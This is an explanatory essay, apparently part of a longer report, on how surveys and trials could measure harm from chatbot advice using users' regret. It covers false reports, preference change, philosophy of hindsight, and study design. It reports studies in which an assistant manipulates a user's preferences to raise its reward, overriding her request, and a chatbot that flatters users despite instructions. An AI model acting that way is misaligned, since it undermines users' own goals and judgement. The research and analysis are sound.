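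False reports outnumber true ones because far more users are unharmed than harmed. Even a small error rate among 990,000 unharmed users produces more reports than a much higher detection rate among 10,000 harmed users. The result changes a great deal if harm is common or if fewer unharmed users blame the chatbot.

| Users harmed | Harmed users who report it | Unharmed users who report it | Survey result | Reports that are correct |
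|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 5% | 5.25% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 5.55% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 1.29% | 23.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 60% |

Doubling the share of harmed users who come forward hardly changes the survey result. Cutting the false-report rate from 5% to 1% makes each report about four times as likely to be correct, but the survey still misses 7,000 harmed people. If chatbots harmed 20% of their users, most reports would be correct even with the original error rates.

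Such a survey would also be poor at detecting changes in harm. Suppose the share of users harmed by the chatbot doubles from 1% to 2%. With the original error rates, the survey result rises from 5.25% to 5.5%. If the chatbot stopped harming anyone, the result would fall only to 5%. Researchers would need roughly 130,000 people in each of two surveys to have a good chance of detecting the doubling, whereas the polls by Uswitch and Pearl each had 2,000.

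The example also treats all harms as equally severe. In practice, the people who can't or won't report harm may include those with the worst outcomes, as the deaths and continuing delusions in the Human Line Project's reports suggest. Someone who lost £100 on a bad share tip can easily report the loss. The 3,000 harmed users who answer yes may therefore have had much milder problems than the 7,000 who don't.

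### When the AI changes what the user wants

All of these calculations assume there is a fact about whether each user ended up worse off, even if a survey measures it wrongly. That assumption is harder to defend when a chatbot changes the values the user judges the result by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied.

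If researchers asked Alice whether she regretted the conversation, she would say no. But when she made the original request, she might have been horrified to learn what the assistant would do. Her later answer is sincere, and she need not be mistaken about what happened.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases mathematically. A reward function scores each action by how much the person wants it. Most methods of training AI assume that this function stays the same, but Carroll and colleagues let it change and let the AI influence how it changes. The total score for the AI's actions then depends on which version of the person does the scoring.

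In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores this at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the AI shows them to him three times, the totals are:

| Who does the scoring | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
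| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A study of retrospective regret judges a conversation by the user's later views. Carroll and colleagues warn that this approach gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, since it ignores the earlier self's objections, though they understand its appeal because people often refine their views over time. A chatbot trained to minimise later regret could succeed by giving better advice or by changing users so that they don't mind bad advice.

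Hindsight feedback worked in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment partly because participants' needs stayed fixed. A chatbot that talks with someone about their life for months may be able to change what they want, which limits the case for hindsight feedback.

Relying on Bob's original preferences would solve his problem but create others. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that always served Charlie's original preferences would encourage those patterns and might prevent him from questioning them. The researchers compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI can hardly do anything.

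The mathematics can't show which changes are good. All the scores could stay the same if the example involved piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories. Many people would side with the child's later self but with Bob's earlier self. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right choice may depend on details that the scores leave out.

### Does being glad show that a choice was right?

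Philosophers have studied a version of this problem that doesn't involve AI. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an ordinary case where the reasoning seems sensible. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work.

Harman considers a 14-year-old girl who is thinking about having a child. The girl can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older, when motherhood would be easier and she would have had more education. The girl's prediction is correct and her later gladness would be reasonable, but neither shows that having a child at 14 is a good decision.

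According to Harman, the girl would be glad because she would by then love a particular child, whom she doesn't love yet. People's reasonable preferences can change with their attachments, even if they learn nothing new. Harman therefore rejects the principle that people should already want whatever they can expect to reasonably want later.

Something similar could happen to Dana. Suppose she meets her future husband while catering a wedding in June. By September she wouldn't want to undo anything that led her to him, including her resignation and the loss of her savings. She could sincerely say that she doesn't regret following the chatbot's advice, even if it was reckless. Because her answer would stem from her love for him, it would be very little evidence of whether the advice was good.

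Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence. The exceptions include gladness that is unreasonable, rests on misleading information or comes from love for somebody, and cases where the person can no longer identify with who they would otherwise have become. Bob's approval of conspiracy theories might fail as evidence because it rests on misleading information, and Dana's gladness fails because it comes from love for her husband.

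Regret may be more trustworthy than gladness in this respect. Harman asks whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was both right and best for them in every way they should care about. They would need an aversion strong enough to make regret reasonable, just as love makes gladness reasonable. She considers someone who accepts torture to save their child's life, but doubts that this person could reasonably regret the choice. She leaves open whether any such case exists.

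If good choices never lead to reasonable, well-informed regret, then such regret would always point to something wrong with the choice, while an equally reasonable lack of regret might mean nothing. But Harman uses "regret" to mean a settled preference, all things considered, for having acted differently. Someone who reports regret in a survey may only be upset, or may have forgotten what they knew at the time.

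Dana made her own decision, but Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers people who shape someone else's life and justify it by saying "you'll be glad I did it". She retells a story about an old clown from a famous French circus family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and as an old man he was grateful. His gratitude doesn't excuse his father, even though his father could have predicted it.

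Howard argues that such reasoning fails because it considers only the future that the action produces. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son might have become a baker and been appalled by the idea. In Howard's view, later attitudes can help justify a decision only if we consider the attitudes the person would have in every relevant future. To judge an AI that influenced Bob, we would have to ask both what he thinks now and what he would have thought if the AI had left him alone.

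Carroll and colleagues propose a similar test. They call an AI's behaviour unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could result would judge it at least as good as having no AI. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails the test because the original Bob objects. But much worthwhile influence could fail too, including the piano lessons.

### Whose judgement should count?

A serious objection to this argument is that it may seem presumptuous for a researcher to tell Alice that a chatbot harmed her if she is content with her life. People have an authority over their own lives that outsiders lack. A person who leaves a religion after long talks with a chatbot may horrify their family and their former self, but it is still their decision to make.

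Some philosophical theories support this. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* describes a long dispute over whether our reasons for acting come only from our desires, only from objective facts about what is valuable, or from both. If they come only from desires, no outside standard can show that Alice wants the wrong things. Shemmer's *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination* (2013) argues that a central version of the desire-based view must also be a view about self-determination.

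The objection is strong enough to rule out simply replacing users' judgements with a researcher's. But it doesn't settle which of Alice's judgements should prevail. She was exercising the same authority when she told the assistant to refuse unhealthy food, and the assistant overrode her. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer accepts that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions. Shemmer also describes a disagreement among philosophers who base reasons on desires about whether only current desires can be the ultimate source of reasons.

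How the change happened also seems to matter. If Alice had weighed the medical evidence and decided that she preferred good meals to a longer life, her new view would deserve respect. It deserves less if the assistant wore down her concerns because that raised its score. Her preference may be equally strong in both cases, so asking her about regret can't distinguish them.

People's authority over their own lives also doesn't cover every part of a claim of harm. A researcher has little basis for contradicting Dana if she says she would rather have had six months of independence than her old salary. But if she says she would have stayed in her job without the chatbot, she is making a claim about cause and effect, and she can be wrong about that like anyone else.

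## How can a study learn more from regret?

A researcher who first contacts Dana in September has to rely on Dana's memory of what she wanted in March, and can only guess what people like her do without a chatbot. Most remedies involve starting the study earlier. The following design is for people about to make a big decision, such as leaving a job.

| Step | What researchers do | Error it addresses |
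|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the conversation | Ask which way the person is leaning, how sure they are and what they expect to happen | Misremembering earlier opinions and forecasts |
| 2. Assignment | Leave it to chance who gets which assistant, or none | Blaming the AI for decisions people would have made anyway |
| 3. The conversation | Keep the transcript, with consent | Forgetting who suggested what |
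| 4. Follow-up | Contact everyone at the same fixed times | Hearing mainly from people with complaints |
| 5. Questions | Ask separately about the result, the way the person decided and what they would otherwise have done | Confusing outcome regret, process regret and the AI's influence |
| 6. Review | Give the transcript to raters who don't know the result | Outcome bias |

Existing studies have tried most of these steps, though usually for other purposes.

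### Before the conversation

In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), 62 people in the middle of a big life decision wrote down their thoughts until they had nothing to add, and then talked to a chatbot. Dana could do something similar in five minutes. In March, she might write that she is 70% likely to resign by the summer and that her business has a 60% chance of surviving its first year. In September, researchers could use those estimates instead of asking her to remember how confident she was.

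Dana's 70% is only a forecast, and people often don't do what they expect to do. But researchers can check how accurate such forecasts are. If 55% of the people without AI who also wrote 70% go on to resign, then 55% is probably a better estimate of the chance that Dana would have resigned without AI.

Asking people questions can change what they do. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 comparisons and found that questionnaires made people about 17% more likely to act, typically by attending a check-up or getting a vaccination. An effect of that size would raise a resignation rate from 10% to 11.7%, though the effect on resignations may be smaller because leaving a job is a much bigger step than attending a check-up. Questions can also cause distress. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomised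 studies in which people reported more anxiety after filling in questionnaires about the consequences of illness.

Asking everyone in a trial the same questions doesn't by itself create a difference between the groups, but it could if the questions changed the conversation. Dana might tell the chatbot that she has two months' savings because she has just written it down, and get better advice than she would have at home. Researchers can test for this by skipping the opening questions for a randomly chosen part of each group.

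### Random assignment

The closest existing model is a trial of career reflection, analysed in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned young adults to reflect on their careers either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by filling in an online form with nearly identical questions. Participants completed four daily surveys before the programme, another after each of its four activities, and further surveys at the end and a month later.

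The daily surveys showed benefits in both groups, so a study of chatbot users alone would probably have reported a success. But in the larger of the trial's two rounds, chatbot users finished slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful about them, than people who had used the form.

Nepal and colleagues could look for a reason because they had all 17,930 turns of conversation. The chatbot praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter them, but the praise wasn't linked to any outcome. The participants it pressed most often to decide ended up with the most doubt. But the pressure may not have caused the doubt. The chatbot asked again when people hesitated, so it may have pressed some people more because they were already doubtful. A new trial could test this by randomly limiting how often the chatbot asks. Even if the pressure does cause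 doubt, that doubt may be good for someone with a bad plan.

The right comparison group depends on the study's claim. It could be people who decide as they would without AI, or users of a second assistant that always asks about savings.

### Keeping the transcript

Zindulka and colleagues showed people their old sentences without indicating who had supplied each idea. A transcript shows who wrote each line, so it should prevent many of the errors they found, though it can't show whether Dana first heard an idea from her sister.

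Researchers can also use logs to prompt people's memories. In *CHOIR* (2025), a month-long test of a chatbot in university research labs, interviewers brought up participants' usage patterns and asked them to explain their choices. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, some participants reread their chat histories and shared screenshots in response to diary questions. Both studies used the logs to get fuller explanations, not to measure how much the logs improve memory.

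Dana would reread her transcript with hindsight, so researchers should ask what she remembers before they show it to her. They can also compare her memory with the transcript to judge how far to trust the memories of participants who withheld their transcripts.

Conversations about big decisions contain a lot of private information. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people $5 each to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The researchers didn't collect the file with names and phone numbers, but they warn that the conversations could still identify someone. They keep the data on secure servers, don't share it and plan to delete it within three years. Dana's transcript would also describe her boss and her sister, who never agreed to take part.

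Karnam and colleagues collected conversations that people had already had, which reduces the risk that participants wrote differently because researchers were watching. Dana would know from the start that someone would read her conversations, and might hold back. Researchers could let her remove passages afterwards, but the removed passages may be the ones that matter most, so researchers should at least ask her to mark where she removed something.

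### Following everyone up

Some people will not answer a follow-up. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, recontacted participants a week after a study of fake news. Of the 4,228 people who completed the original study, 2,282 gave a valid email address and 1,738 (41% of the original group) finished the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues recruited through a paid research panel and kept about 95% of participants for two to three weeks.

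Even a modest number of missing answers can shift the results by more than the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose 800 of 1,000 chatbot users answer a survey and 12% of them, or 96 people, have regrets. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9.6%, if none of the other 200 have regrets, to 29.6%, if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, and researchers can narrow the range by trying harder to reach a random sample of the people who didn't answer.

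A study of career changes might contact everyone after a week, six months and two years. Diaries can fill the gaps, but they aren't necessarily more accurate than later questionnaires. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* (Webb, Hilt and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in four trials, with 412 participants, of meditation apps designed to reduce rumination, the habit of dwelling on distressing thoughts.

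Improvement measured by the diaries was almost unrelated to improvement measured by the questionnaires, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.20. The apps' benefit was also larger in the questionnaires (0.37 standard deviations) than in the diaries (0.14). People may have exaggerated their progress when looking back, but the diaries were also less reliable at measuring change. Improvement on either measure predicted improvement in depression, so both contained useful information.

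Researchers can't correct later answers by a fixed amount either. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* describes one comparison in which people overstated both good and bad feelings when they looked back. In another, people reported worse symptoms in daily entries than in a later questionnaire.

Monthly entries would probably be enough for Dana. They would show when her regret began, which she may not remember accurately. If the regret first appears just after her largest client goes bankrupt, she may be reacting to the bankruptcy rather than to anything the chatbot wrote.

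### What to ask Dana

A leading question would be "Do you regret following the AI's advice to quit your job?" It assumes that the AI advised her to quit and that she did so for that reason. Dana might say yes even if all she regrets is choosing catering. A more neutral set of questions could be:

1. What did you decide about your job, and when?
2. How have things turned out so far, compared with what you expected?
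3. Would you make the same decision again, knowing only what you knew then?
4. Whatever the result, is there anything you would change about how you made the decision?
5. Which of these did you consult: family, friends, colleagues, a professional, websites, an AI, or nobody?
6. Just before you decided, how likely were you to resign, from 0 to 100%? How likely would you have been without each source you consulted?

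The second question is about the outcome, while the third and fourth are about the decision and how she made it. The sixth has her estimate each situation separately, which worked better in Graham and Coppock's experiments. The AI appears only in the fifth question, as one of several sources, so the earlier questions don't suggest it as an explanation. People who never used an AI can answer the same questions, and their answers provide a base rate.

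Suppose Dana answers that things went much worse than expected and that she should have saved more first. She estimates that she was 95% likely to resign, and would have been 85% likely without the chatbot and 60% likely without her sister. Under the leading question, she would have counted as a case of AI harm. Her fuller answers suggest her sister influenced her more than the chatbot did, although they are still her own guesses.

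Researchers can also try to reduce hindsight bias by asking people how things might have gone differently, but they shouldn't ask for too many examples. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave 79 students the passage about the British and the Gurkhas that Fischhoff had used. Students who didn't know who had won gave the eventual winner a 48% chance on average, and those who knew gave 58%. Students who knew the result but first had to list ways the other side could have won gave 54% if they had to list two ways and 68% if they had to list ten. They found it hard to think of ten, and probably concluded from this that the result had been almost inevitable.

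The 54% wasn't significantly different from either the 48% or the 58%, so this is weak evidence that listing two alternatives helps. Asking Dana for one or two is unlikely to do much harm.

Telling people to ignore the result has had mixed success. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked psychology students and professionals to rate how likely a prisoner had been to reoffend at the time of his release. Students who learned that he had later committed a violent offence rated the risk higher, but telling students to disregard the offence reduced the bias. Only 16 students received this instruction, and the professionals showed no significant bias to begin with. Fischhoff drew on much more research when he concluded that warnings have no discernible effect.

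### Advice that nobody gave

A survey without transcripts can still estimate how many answers are false by asking about things that never happened. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) asked 1,200 Americans whether they had seen false headlines from the election campaign. About 15% recalled seeing each headline that had actually circulated, but about 14% also recalled headlines the researchers had invented. Allcott and Gentzkow used the difference, roughly one percentage point, as their measure of true recall.

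False answers were less common in surveys about drugs. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* describes a 1970s survey in which 4% of people said they had used a drug that didn't exist. Those people were also much more likely to report using other drugs, which suggests that some people say yes to almost anything.

A survey like Uswitch's could ask whether advice from an invented chatbot had caused a real problem. If 5% said yes, some of the yes answers about real chatbots would probably be false too. The invented name has to sound plausible, because only people who weren't reading would say yes to an absurd one. This check can't detect people who remember real advice but wrongly blame it for a decision.

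In a trial, researchers could list several pieces of advice, including one that appears in nobody's transcript. Some participants may come to believe they received it, so the researchers should tell them afterwards which item was false. Greene and Murphy corrected their participants in this way, and a week later fewer of them remembered or believed the invented stories. The study had no comparison group without the correction, so part of the decline may have other causes.

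### Raters who don't know the result

The surest way to stop an outcome from influencing a judgement is to hide it from the person judging. Plaum, Visser and colleagues asked 191 Dutch physicians to assess the same medical care with a good result, a bad result or no result given (*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 2024). The table shows how many rated the care adequate.

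| Case | Good result | No result given | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

A bad result made good care look inadequate in the abdominal pain case, and a good result made poor care look better in the chest pain case. The result made no significant difference in a fourth case, where the care was excellent.

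Other medical studies have found similar effects. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors rated the same diagnostic decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 after good results and 5.25 after bad ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011) summarises an older experiment in which anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to judge identical care substandard if the patient suffered a severe injury. In guidance on diagnostic errors, AHRQ PSNet advises hiding the outcome from reviewers and having them assess the process in a structured way.

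Even if raters don't know the result, someone who does can bias them when preparing their material. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a researcher who knows which treatment a patient received and writes a slanted summary for an independent committee. Dana's raters should therefore read the original transcript, without any later messages about the business failing. They should also see what she wrote beforehand about her savings and goals, because they need to know what she wanted to judge whether the advice suited her.

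Raters could answer fixed questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about the user's savings and whether its factual claims were correct. At least two people should rate each transcript separately, since the professionals who helped Luettgau and colleagues build their filter often disagreed about what was harmful. Raters also need a random sample of all the conversations. If they read only those that led to complaints, they will miss bad advice that happened to work.

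These ratings would show whether the advice was reasonable, but not whether Dana followed it or ended up worse off.

### Asking people close to the user

At the start of the study, participants could name someone who knows them well and agree to let researchers contact that person. If Dana named a friend, researchers could ask the friend in March how likely Dana seemed to resign, and in September how Dana was sleeping and whether she had withdrawn from people. The Human Line Project's accounts suggest that people close to a user may notice isolation or loss of insight but seldom know what the chatbot wrote, so the transcript is the best source for questions about its advice.

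Researchers should collect these reports in every group and not tell the friend which group Dana is in, because a friend who distrusts AI might notice more problems after knowing Dana had used it. Dana's sister would be a poor choice if she had encouraged the resignation, because she might prefer to blame the chatbot. The most isolated users may have nobody to name, and others may not want a relative involved, so this check will miss some of the people who need it most.

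### A trial with 1,000 people in each group

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people who are thinking of leaving their jobs, half to use a chatbot and half to decide without AI. A year later, everyone reports whether they regret their decision. In the chatbot group, 12% do, compared with 10% in the other group. These figures include people who regret staying, because the chatbot may have affected who left.

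The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 2 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or about −0.7 to 4.7 points. The chatbot might have slightly reduced regret or increased it by almost half. The result doesn't establish either that the chatbot caused regret or that it made no difference.

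If the true difference is 2 points, a trial of this size has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, the number needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.02² ≈ 3,840.

If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit 4,800 per group, or 9,600 in total. That is about four times as many as Luettgau and colleagues recruited.

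The trial estimates the average effect of being *assigned* a chatbot, compared with deciding without AI. Some people will ignore their assignment. If 80% of the chatbot group and 20% of the other group use one, the assignment changed behaviour for 60% of people. If the assignment affected regret only by changing whether people used a chatbot, a 2-point effect of assignment would mean an average effect of 2 / 0.6 = 3.3 points on those whose behaviour it changed.

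Even a much larger trial couldn't show whose regret the chatbot caused. Each person either used the chatbot or didn't, so nobody can observe both results for the same person. Here are two ways that 1,000 people could produce exactly the same rates:

| How the person would feel | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with or without the chatbot | 100 | 0 |
| Regret only with the chatbot | 20 | 120 |
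| Regret only without it | 0 | 100 |
| No regret either way | 880 | 780 |
| Total regret with the chatbot | 120 | 120 |
| Total regret without it | 100 | 100 |

If Dana were one of the 120 chatbot users with regrets, the probability that she would have had none without the chatbot could be anywhere from one in six to certainty. This range holds only if 12% and 10% are the exact true rates, so the real uncertainty is greater.

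Dana's answers from before the conversation can help a little. Suppose half of each group had nearly decided and half were undecided. Among the undecided, 15% had regrets with the chatbot and 11% without it. Among those who had nearly decided, 9% had regrets either way. The overall rates would still be 12% and 10%. Dana had nearly decided, so she would be in the half where the chatbot made no average difference, but it could still have harmed her and helped someone else in that half.

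The trial should also compare income, savings and well-being between the groups, because a flattering chatbot might leave people poorer but happier with their choices.

### When random assignment would be unethical

Researchers shouldn't assign someone in a mental health crisis to a chatbot they expect to make things worse. But they may be able to compare an ordinary assistant with a safer one, if the ordinary one is safe enough for the participants. They can also filter harmful replies and tell participants to treat the advice with caution, as Luettgau and colleagues did, but they then learn less about harmful advice.

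A study can also simulate the consequences. Liang and colleagues did this when training their chatbots, partly because exposing people to real ones is ethically difficult. A participant could make a decision for an imaginary worker and then learn how the business fared. This is safe, but people may take more risks with an imaginary salary than with their own.

Researchers can also study changes that companies make for their own reasons. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and steering became more prominent after the release of GPT-4o. Researchers could compare regret among people who made similar decisions shortly before and after such a release. The comparison would be unreliable if the job market changed in the same months, or if the new model attracted different users.

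If none of this is possible, researchers can record people's leanings before they decide, let them choose whether to consult an AI, and follow up with everyone. They can then compare users and non-users who started with similar plans, savings and confidence. This removes some of the differences between the groups, but not unmeasured ones. For example, if people tend to turn to a chatbot after their friends have advised against a plan, the users will include more people with bad plans.
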